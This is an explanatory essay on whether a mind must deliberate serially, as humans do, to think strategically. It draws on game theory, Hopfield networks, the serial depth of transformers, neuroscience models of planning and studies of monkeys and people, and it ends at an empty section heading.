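# Must a Mind Reason as Humans Do to Think Strategically?

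## What it means to reason in the human way

Strategic cognition means choosing and revising plans over many steps, in situations that are partly new and often involve other agents with their own plans. A general does this, and so does a couple bargaining over the price of a house. According to a partial account from research on the mind and brain, people think of one possible course of action, imagine where it would lead, judge the result, and then consider another. Researchers in neuroscience, the theory of computation and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether every system that handles such decisions well must work in roughly this way. The question matters to people who forecast AI capabilities because a program without some feature of human deliberation may lack something it will need, or may reach the same decisions another way.

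### One decision, made three ways

Suppose a small firm is deciding whether to enter a market that a larger rival already holds. If the small firm stays out, it earns $4 million a year and the rival earns $10 million. If it enters, the rival can either start a price war, and each firm earns $3 million, or share the market, and each earns $6 million. The rival has announced that it will start a price war if the small firm enters.

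Game theorists solve this by working backward from the end. Once the small firm has entered, the rival earns 3 by fighting and 6 by sharing, so a rival that cares only about this market will share. The threat is then empty, and the small firm earns 6 by entering, against 4 by staying out. But the rival may own shops in twenty other towns and accept a loss here to deter entrants there. If p is the chance of a price war, entry is worth 3p + 6(1 − p), which exceeds 4 only when p is below two thirds. The payoffs don't determine p, so the small firm has to estimate it from what it knows of the rival and revise the estimate as prices change. *Children's strategic theory of mind*, a study of 3- to 9-year-olds, describes human strategic interaction in these terms, as reasoning about other people's behaviour and mental states combined with a grasp of their incentives.

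The firm's owner would probably imagine entering, picture the rival cutting prices, ask how long the rival could keep them low, and only then consider another plan, such as trying one town first. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments on this kind of thinking. Most models of it use a decision tree, in which each branch is a possible action that leads to further choices. With K options at each of N choices, the tree has K^N complete paths, so ten possible prices over five rounds give 100,000 paths. People cope by dropping branches that look bad early and by breaking the task into parts. Brain recordings show a rapid kind of simulation, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and a slower kind that takes about 800 milliseconds per imagined state and is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning.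 At the slower pace, visiting every state in the five-round tree once would take about a day.

A program built like a chess engine would treat the decision as search, which means generating possible continuations at the time of decision and comparing them. Someone must first specify the moves available to each firm and the payoff from each outcome. The program then lays out entry, the rival's replies, the replies to those and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the scores back towards the start, assuming each firm picks what suits it best. In the entry game, this is the game theorist's reasoning from the end, done faster. Other programs play out many simulated continuations and average the results.

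In the strongest game programs, a neural network guides the search. The network consists of many simple units and the connections between them, and training adjusts the strengths of those connections, which are called weights. The network holds amortised computation, meaning work done in training and stored in the weights so that the network can produce a good answer quickly when the program must decide.

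A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in the situation as text and continues the text. It can give a one-word verdict immediately or write out intermediate steps first, in which case the result reads like an adviser's memo. *Failure to Mix* (2025), a paper on how badly language models randomise, gives an example. A startup must choose between a luxury and an affordable product while a hostile incumbent tries to match its choice. If the incumbent succeeds, the startup earns nothing; an unmatched luxury product earns $10 million and an unmatched affordable one $15 million. The model's text proceeds level by level: the affordable product earns more, the incumbent can see this and will probably block it, so luxury is the better reply.

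Each of those steps builds on the one before, but the reasoning stops one step too soon, because an incumbent who follows the same argument will block luxury instead. The game-theoretic solution is to choose luxury with 60% probability, which guarantees an average of $6 million whatever the incumbent does.

All three might well answer "enter" to the market-entry question, but the processes behind their answers could have much or little in common.

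### Steps that wait and steps that don't

A serial step is a computation that cannot start until an earlier one has produced its result. In parallel computation, many operations run at once because none depends on another's result. Most real computations combine the two. A computation's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of serial steps.

Adding eight numbers shows the difference between total work and serial depth. A clerk who keeps a running total makes seven additions, each of which must wait for the one before, so the serial depth is 7. Four clerks can instead add the numbers in pairs, then two of them can add the four results in pairs, and one can add the final two. They still make seven additions, but the depth is only 3. Extra clerks don't reduce the depth of a price war in which each week's price is a reply to the rival's price the week before. Nobody can work out week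 eight before week seven unless someone finds a formula that gives the later price directly.

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the same point with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, whereas in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may need as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles.

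Neural networks have a serial depth too, and for small ones a person can count it by hand. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, do so for a network with one input number, two layers of four units each, and one output. In the first layer, all four units simultaneously multiply the input by a weight and replace a negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four incoming numbers by weights (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative sum with zero (1 step). The output multiplies and adds four numbers in the same way, which takes 3 steps. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps, although the network performs 47 operations in total.

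### How a network settles

Theories of human deliberation rely on a form of parallel computation called settling, which looks rather different from clerks adding in pairs. In settling, a network moves into an attractor, a stable pattern of activity that it can reach from many nearby starting patterns. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), written for that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares settling to a ball rolling through a landscape and coming to rest in the nearest valley.

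One of the laureates, the physicist John Hopfield, had described the standard example four decades earlier. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, connected every unit to every other and let each take one of two values. He used 0 and 1. The arithmetic is easier with +1 and −1, the version that Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, set out. (They also divide every weight by the number of units, which rescales the energy below and changes nothing else.)

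A network of four units is enough to show how this works. Suppose we want it to store the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1). The weight w_ij between units i and j is the product of their stored values, so it is +1 if the two should agree and −1 if they should differ. No unit connects to itself. To update a unit, we multiply the value of each of the other three units by its connecting weight, add the products, and give the unit the sign of the total.

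If we flip the second unit, the network starts at (+1, +1, +1, −1). The table shows what the rule does to each unit from there.

| Unit | Value now | Total from the other three | Value after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 + 1 + 1 = +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 − 1 + 1 = +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 | −1 |

Only the wrong unit changes, whichever unit the rule visits first, and the stored pattern is back.

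Hopfield's proof that such a network eventually stops changing uses an energy function borrowed from the physics of magnets, E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, where s_i is the current value of unit i and the sum runs over all i and j that differ. The sum counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that, so each of the six pairs contributes −1 if its two values fit their weight and +1 if they clash. When the second unit is flipped, its three pairs clash and the other three fit, so E is 0. After the update, all six fit and E is −6. An update never raises the energy, and no single flip can lower it below −6, so the network stays in that state.

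With two units wrong, the energy is +2, and which unit updates first determines whether the network ends in the stored pattern or in its mirror image (−1, +1, −1, +1), which also has energy −6. Hopfield saw both effects in larger networks. Mirror images were stable, and an ambiguous starting state led at random to one of the memories it most resembled. In his simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, a start with up to five wrong units reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time.

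If the units represent features of a situation and the weights represent which features tend to occur together, the resting pattern is a compromise among many considerations, and the network reaches it without running through a list of alternatives. Settling is also quick, taking about four update attempts per unit in Hopfield's 30-unit networks. But the same units cannot hold two different patterns at once, so a system that uses such a network to compare two plans has to form them one at a time.

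That limitation fits the account in *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*. Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2021) propose that the cortex settles on one plan, other circuits accept or reject it, and a rejection starts the cycle again. In this report, "human organisation" means settling on one candidate through parallel processing, evaluating it, and moving to the next if it is rejected.

### How a language model computes

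Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a series of similar layers. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. The program uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the layers again. The model makes one such run, called a forward pass, for each token it writes.

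A forward pass does many computations in parallel, but the number of layers largely determines the limit on its serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues computed such limits for Gemma 3, a family of openly available Google models. They found a limit of 4,490 steps for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest, even on the longest texts the models accept. Each step is an elementary operation such as a single addition, so these figures shouldn't be read as thousands of thoughts, and the true minimum number of steps may be much lower.

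In an ordinary transformer, information travels only upwards through the layers. A result at the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token, which the next pass takes in. This is why written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is important. It consists of intermediate steps that a language model writes as text before it answers. Raschka, who writes about the design of these models, gives the example of finding two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model tries 5 and 5, computes a product of 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. The text serves as a scratch pad and also lengthens the computation, since writing a thousand tokens runs up to a thousand forward passes in sequence. Raschka cautions that the text may not faithfully describe everything that happens inside the model.

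A network may do some of its reasoning in its internal numbers without writing it as text, which is called hidden-state reasoning. Every forward pass has room for some of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much room there is by "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable point and the next. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a refined version of the measure to openly available models and found that it follows the number of layers closely, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly over recent years. Designers can increase it through methods such as recurrent depth, in which a model called a looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before writing the next token.

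### Three readings of "the human way"

Somebody who doubts that a machine can plan without reasoning as people do may have any of three claims in mind.

The most demanding claim is that strategic cognition needs the physical mechanism of human thought, or something very like it, with neurons that settle into attractors and chemical signals that adjust them according to which plans worked. A weaker claim concerns how steps are organised. It requires a system to form one candidate, evaluate it and move to the next, whether in cells or silicon. The weakest claim requires only a long chain of steps in which later results build on earlier ones, and the chain may be arranged in ways no person would recognise.

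Real systems can have some of these features without the others. The four-unit network above shares a simplified mechanism with theories of the cortex, but it never evaluates anything and so lacks the human organisation. A chess engine has long chains of dependent steps, since the value of a move depends on the value of the replies to it. Yet it may keep thousands of half-explored continuations in memory and spread them over many processors, rather than considering one at a time. A language model that writes out a plan, criticises it and writes another comes close to the human organisation in its written output, but the machinery producing each word has no close counterpart in the brain's chemistry.

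These readings are easy to confuse because behaviour is the easiest evidence to get, and behaviour alone can't establish whether any of them is true. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four language models play 144 small games, the complete set in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes without ties. Three of the models chose the action that game theory recommends less often as the games became more complex, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.42. The correlation for people playing the same games was −0.44, so the outward behaviour of these models closely resembled that of people.

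The researchers also examined the internal activity of two of the models, versions of Qwen2.5 from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The two versions made almost identical choices but arrived at them by different internal routes. In both, the researchers could tell from this activity whether the payoffs favoured the recommended action. The later version chose that action about five percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in the strength of this internal signal, even after allowing for the payoffs themselves. In the earlier version, the researchers found no reliable link between the signal and the choice.

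The tasks were single decisions with all the payoffs visible, which are much simpler than strategic thinking, and nobody recorded brain activity for comparison. Still, if two nearly identical models can behave the same way while using different mechanisms, then similar behaviour in a model and a person is weak evidence that they compute alike.

### Necessary in principle, or at an affordable cost

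The word "necessary" also has to be used carefully. Suppose that 50 yes-or-no facts describe every situation the small firm could face. Someone with unlimited time could work out the best action for each combination and write it in a table. The firm could then look up the right row instead of reasoning. The table would have 2^50 rows, about a million billion, and with 100 facts it would have about 10^30.

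When Brown-Cohen and colleagues define serial depth, they note that a giant lookup table can compute any function of a fixed number of inputs in a short chain of steps. If tables of any size were allowed, hardly anything would count as deep, so they consider only circuits whose size is bounded by a polynomial in the number of weights in the network. This excludes tables that grow exponentially.

In principle, then, a decision with a finite list of possible situations requires no long chain of reasoning. The claims worth arguing about concern the resources needed to do without one. Liu and colleagues point out that designers can often make a network shallower by making it exponentially wider, but that such a network would need exponentially many weights and a similarly impractical amount of training data. Their argument rests on a widely held but unproved belief in complexity theory that some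 problems with reasonably fast step-by-step solutions have no comparably efficient parallel ones.

They add two qualifications. A problem can be serial in general even if most cases that come up in practice have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may take much less computation than an exact one. Both apply to the small firm, which doesn't need the perfect price if a decent one keeps it in business.

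Which ways of reasoning are practical also depends on the reasoner's resources. A person has one brain, which takes most of a second for each consciously imagined step, and a few decades of experience. A company can train a game program on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, and store the results as amortised computation. Resources also matter when reasoning about other people. *Planning with Theory of Mind*, a review of how people plan to change what others think and do, contrasts that ability with less demanding substitutes, such as predicting statistically what others will do or repeating whatever has worked on them before. A substitute that fails a person with little experience of a rival may work for a machine with a great deal of it, at least while the rival behaves as before. So the way of organising thought that best suits a brain could be a poor choice for a data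 centre, and evidence that people need it would not settle whether machines do.

### Four views

Four positions on the question have serious support.

Herd and colleagues hold that complex decisions in new situations require considering the options one at a time, with the brain's full parallel processing power applied to each.

Liu and colleagues hold that many important problems require long chains of dependent steps, whatever organisation supplies them.

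A third position, based on the record of game-playing programs, is that search and amortised computation can produce strong strategic play by methods quite unlike human deliberation.

The remaining view is that capable systems come to resemble human reasoners whether or not anyone designs them to. The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada defends a closely related view in a podcast interview, Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). He argues that the cognition of today's language models is already more human-like than people suppose.

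## The case that complex decisions need human-style deliberation

Some neural networks settle into a stable pattern and stay there, whereas people go on to the next thought, so these networks are an odd model of thinking. David Rumelhart and colleagues, who helped revive neural networks as models of the mind, addressed this problem in 1986 in *Schemata and Sequential Thought*. Their answer became the starting point for the view that complex decisions need thinking organised as it is in humans.

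### Thought as a series of settled patterns

Rumelhart and colleagues began from the fact that a set of units can hold only one pattern at a time, which they called "enforced seriality". They guessed that the network takes a few tenths of a second to settle into a pattern, then stays in roughly the same state for about half a second. On those figures, recognising a face takes a single parallel process, while working out how to answer a threat takes several in sequence. They also suggested that people are conscious mainly of the stable states, which would explain why thinking feels like a sequence.

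The network often moves from one state to the next because the world has changed, sometimes as a result of the thinker's own actions. To explain how someone can think without acting, Rumelhart and colleagues proposed a second network that predicts how the world would respond to an action. When the first network receives this prediction instead of real input, the two networks together produce a mental simulation.

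Researchers built a small neural network that played tic-tac-toe. It had 18 units for the pieces on the board, 9 for the possible moves and 40 in between that detected patterns along a line, such as two of the opponent's pieces. Given a position, the network settled on a move. A nearly identical network then settled on the opponent's likely reply. When connected, the two networks could play out an imaginary game.

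The chapter has a different explanation for long chains of exact reasoning. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but someone who has learned the method can see that the last digit is 6, write it down, then look at the page again and see the next step. With practice, people can imagine the page instead. If this is right, part of human serial reasoning is a skill learned from other people and partly shaped by the use of pencil and paper.

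The pair of tic-tac-toe networks had no part that could reject a move and prompt another. Later theories attributed that job to particular brain circuits. In *How Limited Systematicity Emerges* (2014), O'Reilly, Petrov and colleagues argued that the brain first tries fast systems that respond to the whole context and work best in familiar cases. If those fail, slow, step-by-step processing takes over in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions.

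### The 2021 model step by step

Herd and colleagues built a working simulation of this, called the Proposer-Predictor-Actor-Critic model. We can use the small firm's owner to illustrate what each part does.

The Proposer, in the cortex, takes in the situation and current goal and settles on one plan, such as entering the rival's market. As in Hopfield's network, the connection weights determine which pattern it settles on.

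The Predictor, also mainly in the cortex, first predicts the state that the plan would lead to, such as a price war. It then predicts what that state would yield and whether this matches the goal. The brain can skip the Predictor, which saves time but usually makes decisions less accurate.

The Actor, in the basal ganglia, receives the predicted value and accepts or rejects the plan. Its "Go" and "NoGo" pathways compete, and their strengths depend on which predictions led to reward in the past. If Go wins, the plan becomes active in the prefrontal cortex and guides behaviour. If NoGo wins, the units that represented the plan become less active for a while, a different plan wins in the Proposer, and the cycle starts again.

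The Critic learns to predict rewards and compares each prediction with the actual reward. If it predicts a reward of 0.7 and the plan earns nothing, it sends a signal of −0.7, which in the brain would be a dip in dopamine. This signal trains the Proposer and the Actor, while the Predictor learns from the outcome. The main simulations contained no punishments, so a smaller reward than predicted was the only sign of a mistake. Without the Critic, the model learned only from its successes and came to accept every plan.

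In *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing*, O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) propose a wider theory in which the same kind of circuit also runs as an outer loop that controls how much effort goes into a decision. When time is short or little is at stake, the outer loop accepts the first proposal, and the result looks like a habit. When more is at stake, it prompts predictions and further proposals. On this view, deliberation is a long series of quick, automatic decisions. O'Reilly and colleagues think this ability to break a problem into steps, with a yes-or-no decision at each, gives humans their cognitive advantage over other animals, which have similar circuits. In an early draft of the 2021 paper, Herd and colleagues emphasise that the basal ganglia can hold back an action that the cortex already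 strongly favours, which gives a person time to consider something else.

### What the simulations found

The simulated task has 10 situations, 5 plans and 4 goals, which makes 200 combinations (the paper gives 240, apparently a slip). Each plan in each situation leads to one fixed result, and each result yields one outcome. The model receives a reward if the outcome matches its goal. Herd and colleagues trained the model on 36 of the 40 pairs of situation and goal, then tested it on the other 4, which were new combinations of familiar situations and goals.

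The network was small, with 975 units, including 100 in each of its three cortical layers. It could consider at most five plans before time ran out. The researchers ran each version 50 times from different random starting weights. Choosing plans at random succeeded 32.3% of the time.

| Version | Success on trained pairs | Success on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 95.9% | 47.7% |
| Plans proposed at random | 95.8% | 92.0% |
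| Predictor forecasts only a plan's value | 92.9% | 25.9% |
| Predictor not divided into stages | 89.0% | 20.6% |
| No Predictor | 69.9% | 21.1% |

The full model became faster with practice. After 500 rounds of training, its first proposal was correct 74.2% of the time, so it needed fewer cycles per decision. But the Actor had also learned to accept the Proposer's first proposal, and it still tended to do so on new pairs, where that proposal was right only 22.4% of the time. Herd and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how habits form.

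The version with random proposals was slower because it never learned which plans to try first. But its Actor had no basis for relying on the first plan, and the system did almost as well on new pairs as on trained ones.

Changing the Predictor did the most damage to performance on new pairs. One version predicted only how good a plan would be, without predicting what would happen. Another made all the same predictions as the full model but did not learn them in separate stages, and it failed on new pairs even with four times as many units in each cortical layer. Without any Predictor, the model performed at chance on the trained pairs until the researchers adjusted the Actor's threshold, which raised its score to 51.7%. Adding a punishment for failure brought it to 69.9%. (The paper's text and tables disagree on whether this version kept the Proposer.)

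Herd and colleagues also used the model to study risk. Strengthening the NoGo pathway made it accept fewer bad plans. In another test, they gave the cortical layers mostly bad or mostly good examples, to imitate learning from other people's experience. The model chose a bad plan 7.9% of the time after the bad examples and 46.6% of the time after the good ones.

These results are good evidence that predicting in stages helps with new combinations. A model with separate predictions of where each plan leads and what each place offers can combine them for a goal it has never pursued there. The results provide much less evidence about whether plans must be considered one at a time, because every version considered them that way and none evaluated all five in parallel. The version that did best on new pairs also lacked the learned Proposer, the part that settles on a promising plan.

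The researchers also built the two stages into the network by hand. They accept that an ordinary network can learn to break a problem into parts, but point out that such networks receive millions of training examples, while an animal or person faces between a handful and a few thousand decisions of a given kind. They leave open how the brain finds the right stages. The task also involves a single choice with fixed consequences and no opponent, so it leaves out much of what makes a decision strategic.

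### Recordings from monkeys

The model's central prediction is that the brain evaluates one option at a time when a decision is complex and fairly new. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence from animals fits parallel evaluation, but they cite two experiments that suggest animals evaluate options one at a time. Both used recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that responds to how rewarding things are.

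Hunt, Malalasekera and colleagues (2018), in *Triple dissociation of attention and decision computations across prefrontal cortex*, recorded single neurons while monkeys chose between two options. Each option had two picture cues, one for the probability of a juice reward and one for its size, and the monkeys saw the cues one after another. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected a comparison between the value of the cue the monkey was looking at and the values of earlier cues. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the brain's midline, reflected changes in belief, evidence building towards a decision and the upcoming action.

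Herd and colleagues interpret Hunt and colleagues' neural data as showing that the brain compares one option with the best so far, then accepts or rejects it. But the experiment hid all but one cue at a time, so the neurons had to respond to the cues in sequence. Hunt and colleagues considered their data compatible both with this serial process and with a model in which evidence for the two options accumulates at the same time while attention shifts between them.

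Rich and Wallis (2016) avoided this problem by showing both options at once. They trained a decoder, a program that estimates from neural activity which option the neurons represent, and applied it moment by moment as monkeys chose between two of four pictures. The activity switched back and forth between the options, with weak evidence for one whenever the evidence for the other was strong. The pattern of switching predicted whether the monkey would choose quickly or hesitate. Herd and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model, but they note that this is unsurprising because they designed it to work serially.

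Other experiments connect this switching to attention. In *Covert shift of attention modulates the value encoding in the orbitofrontal cortex*, a study of two monkeys, the recorded activity followed the value of whichever item the animal was attending to. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, two macaques saw two risky offers, one on each side of a screen, shown one at a time with a blank delay after each. During the delays, the monkeys tended to look at the empty places where the offers had been. This brought back the neural response to the offer that had appeared there, and the longer a monkey looked, the more likely it was to choose that offer. Of the animal evidence, this is perhaps the closest to a person reconsidering a plan.

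Hayden and Moreno-Bote, in *A neuronal theory of sequential economic choice*, generalise from findings of this kind to propose that the brain evaluates only the option at the focus of attention, then either accepts it or rejects it and moves to another. They object to parallel schemes partly because the brain would need redundant copies of its machinery for valuing things, one for each option.

But other recordings suggest that the brain does track several values at once. *Covert valuation for information sampling and choice* (Butler, Muller and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of task as Hunt and colleagues and recorded 586 neurons in four brain regions of two monkeys. In some trials, all four cues appeared at once. The monkeys looked at only 2.5 and 2.15 of them on average before choosing, but the cues they never looked at still affected their choices. Including those cues in a statistical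 model raised the share of choices it predicted from 72% to 84% for one monkey and from 75% to 81% for the other.

The neurons showed both kinds of processing. In most of the regions, they responded to the cues in turn. The response to the first cue peaked 270 to 390 milliseconds after the first eye movement, and the response to the second mostly peaked between 480 and 510 milliseconds. But the anterior cingulate cortex encoded all four cues within 60 milliseconds of the start of the trial, and the strength of its early response to a cue predicted where the monkey would look next.

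A defender of the 2021 model can explain part of this, since the Proposer also works in parallel when it selects a candidate. The effect of unseen cues on the final choice is harder to explain, because it means that information about an option can influence the choice even if that option is never taken up for evaluation.

A rival account of the orbitofrontal cortex holds that separate cells encode the value of each offer and that the region compares them. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the values of the offers. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found many neurons there that encode the difference in value between two options. Encoding that difference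 requires information about both options, although the value of one may come from memory.

A reviewer of the *Covert shift of attention* study argued that if attention controlled the cells that encode individual offers, the cells' random fluctuations should rise and fall together and should predict the animal's choice. Earlier measurements had found only weak effects of both kinds. Parallel competition would also fit the kind of network that Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco (2010) describe in *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain*, in which each option has its own group of neurons and the groups compete until one wins. The network reaches a decision by settling once, without considering the options one after another.

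Wallis points out that researchers can train a decoder on a picture by showing an animal the picture many times, but they have no equally clear way to establish what the animal was considering during a decision.

The monkeys' long practice at these tasks is the main difficulty for the argument. Herd and colleagues expect the brain to consider options in parallel when a choice is well practised, so they were surprised that a choice between left and right produced such serial-looking signals. They suggest that the brain may consider one option at a time even in simple, fast decisions, although this is not the best method computationally. If so, the brain is more serial than their model requires, but it is harder to argue that it works this way because serial processing improves its decisions.

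### Delays, ignition and ten bits per second

Researchers usually cannot record single neurons in people, so they look for evidence of serial processing in how quickly people respond and how much people can do at once.

In a typical dual-task experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, then sees a letter and presses the matching key. If the letter comes soon after the tone, the key press is late, often by a few hundred milliseconds. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things together but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose perceiving each signal takes 100 milliseconds and choosing each response takes 200. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the person has perceived it at 150 but cannot start choosing a key until the first choice ends at 300, a wait of 150 milliseconds. Shortening the gap by a millisecond lengthens the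 wait by a millisecond, and experiments with short gaps find roughly this relationship.

Practice can remove most of the delay. In 2001, Eric Schumacher and colleagues found that after five practice sessions, some people could do two such tasks together with almost no loss, at least when one task used the eyes and hands and the other used the ears and voice. Herd and colleagues would expect this result. The delays before practice, though, occur in tasks that need no deliberation, so they are evidence of a general bottleneck but don't show that it is useful for planning.

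Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and that one content at a time becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others developed a neural version of the theory and looked for the moment of broadcast, which they call ignition. In their experiments, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second with a mask that sometimes prevents people from seeing it. When people miss the word, activity in the visual areas fades. When they see it, activity spreads suddenly to frontal and parietal regions about 300 milliseconds after the word appears. According to the theory, people often miss a second target that follows a first by 200 to 500 milliseconds because the first still occupies the workspace.

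A large test in 2025 produced mixed results. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, measured brain activity in 256 people using three methods. The workspace theory predicted another ignition when a picture disappeared, but the researchers generally did not find it. Even if ignition holds up, it concerns which content becomes conscious. A workspace that holds one content at a time could hold a comparison of three plans as easily as a single plan.

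Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology quantified the bottleneck in their 2025 paper *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated how many bits of information human behaviour expresses per second. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 65 bits, and a champion who solves it blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds, which gives about 12 bits per second. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits per second.

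The estimate measures output, which is a poor guide to how much computation produced it. A chess program may examine millions of positions before choosing one of 30 legal moves, and that choice carries about 5 bits. Zheng and Meister's explanation of human slowness also supports the view that it is a constraint. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body towards food and away from danger, and that abstract thought still works like following a path, one route at a time. A machine without a body to steer would not inherit that limit.

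People process some things in parallel even while making a decision. In *Dissociable neural mechanisms track evidence accumulation for selection of attention versus action*, Shenhav, Straccia and colleagues (2018) scanned people who had to decide how much attention to give two changing features of a display while also choosing a response. Different regions of the prefrontal cortex tracked the information relevant to each decision.

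The evidence supports a brain in which extensive parallel processing feeds a narrow serial stage. It is strongest for simple choices that take about a second. For longer decisions, such as planning a business over hours or weeks, Herd and colleagues describe their support as indirect, and they accept that behaviour alone can't easily refute the model. Decades of behavioural experiments on visual search failed to establish whether people search serially or in parallel, and in at least one case other scientists have reinterpreted neural recordings of a multi-step decision as a single parallel process.

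This does not show that a machine must also consider plans one at a time unless there is a reason why doing so works better.

### Keeping the plans apart

Herd and colleagues' main computational reason is the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together. Suppose the firm's owner has one set of neurons for the size of a plan and another for its risk. If she thinks of "enter everywhere, high risk" and "enter one town, low risk" together, neurons for all four features are active, and nothing marks which risk goes with which size. In experiments by the psychologist Anne Treisman, people made this kind of error when they glimpsed coloured letters, sometimes combining the colour of one with the shape of another. Considering one plan at a time avoids the confusion, because all the active features then belong to the same plan.

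But the 2021 paper says that additional learning can also resolve binding problems. A network could learn a separate unit for each combination, such as "one town, low risk". For Herd and colleagues' task, that would take 200 units in place of the 19 that represent the plans, situations and goals separately. The number of combinations grows quickly with more features. Ten features with five possible values each need only 50 units if represented separately, but they have almost ten million combinations, most of which nobody has experienced. The defenders therefore reply that learning can bind the features of familiar decisions but has not yet done so for new ones.

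The reply works against a network that needs a unit for every combination of features, but networks can keep features together in other ways. In their 2014 chapter, O'Reilly and colleagues describe a model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia in which one area can refer indirectly to what another area holds. The model can handle an item in a role that the item did not have in training. A system can also store each plan separately. A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token, so two plans in a text don't have to share units, although the model can still mix them up. The binding argument therefore shows that a parallel system needs some way to keep plans apart, and taking turns is one.

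### The price of sharing what one has learned

Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have developed a more general argument from how networks learn. A person shown a coloured word can name the colour, read the word aloud, or press a key for either the colour or the word. A network learns these four tasks fastest if they share one representation of the colour, one of the word, one for speaking and one for pressing. Whatever it learns about words then helps with both word tasks.

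Suppose the network tries to name the colour aloud while pressing a key for the word. The two tasks conflict even though they share no input or output. Naming the colour switches on "colour" and "speech", and pressing the key switches on "word" and "hand". With "word" and "speech" both on, the pathway for reading aloud is also open, so the word interferes with naming the colour. To avoid this, the network has to do the tasks one at a time or build separate pathways.

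Separate pathways take longer to learn, and less of that learning transfers to new tasks. Musslick and Cohen conclude that a system which must learn quickly should share representations between tasks, even though it can then do little at once, while one with time to practise can separate them. Their account fits what happens when people practise two tasks together. It also explains a limit on multitasking without assuming that the brain is short of neurons, since adding units doesn't help much if the tasks still share them.

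The argument extends naturally to plans, because evaluating two plans means doing the same task twice, with exactly the same units.

The brain has no quick way around the conflict between learning quickly and working in parallel, because what it has learned about price wars is stored in one set of connections, which it can't temporarily copy to another patch of cortex. A computer can apply one set of weights to many inputs at once, with separate working memory for each. Five copies of Herd and colleagues' trained Predictor could evaluate all five plans at the same time and would give the same forecasts as one copy used five times. The conflict is therefore real for a single network, but much weaker for software that can run as many copies as its owner will pay for.

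### The whole brain for one option

Herd and colleagues also argue that an important decision deserves every relevant part of the brain, and that using all of those parts to consider one option at a time is better than dividing them among several options at once.

Evaluating plans one at a time is better than evaluating them all at once if half a machine can do less than half as much as the whole. Suppose a machine performs 100 operations a second and has ten seconds to evaluate five plans. It can spend two seconds on each plan at full speed, or work on all five for ten seconds at 20 operations a second each. If dividing the machine loses no capacity, each plan gets 200 operations either way. A loss is plausible for a brain, where the knowledge needed to judge a plan is spread over many regions and no region has a spare, but a data centre may not have this problem.

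Defenders can reply more convincingly that a person learns from each plan she rejects. After picturing a ruinous price war, the firm's owner looks for a plan that wouldn't provoke one and thinks of trying a single town. Five evaluations that run at the same time can't inform one another in this way. But the 2021 model doesn't yet capture this advantage. When its Actor rejects a plan, the only change in the Proposer is that the plan becomes less active, so the next proposal doesn't take into account why the last one failed. The reply also supports any reasoning in serial steps, whether or not it is organised as human reasoning is. A program could evaluate a hundred plans together, learn from all the failures and then produce a hundred better ones, without ever considering plans one at a time.

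### Chains of any length

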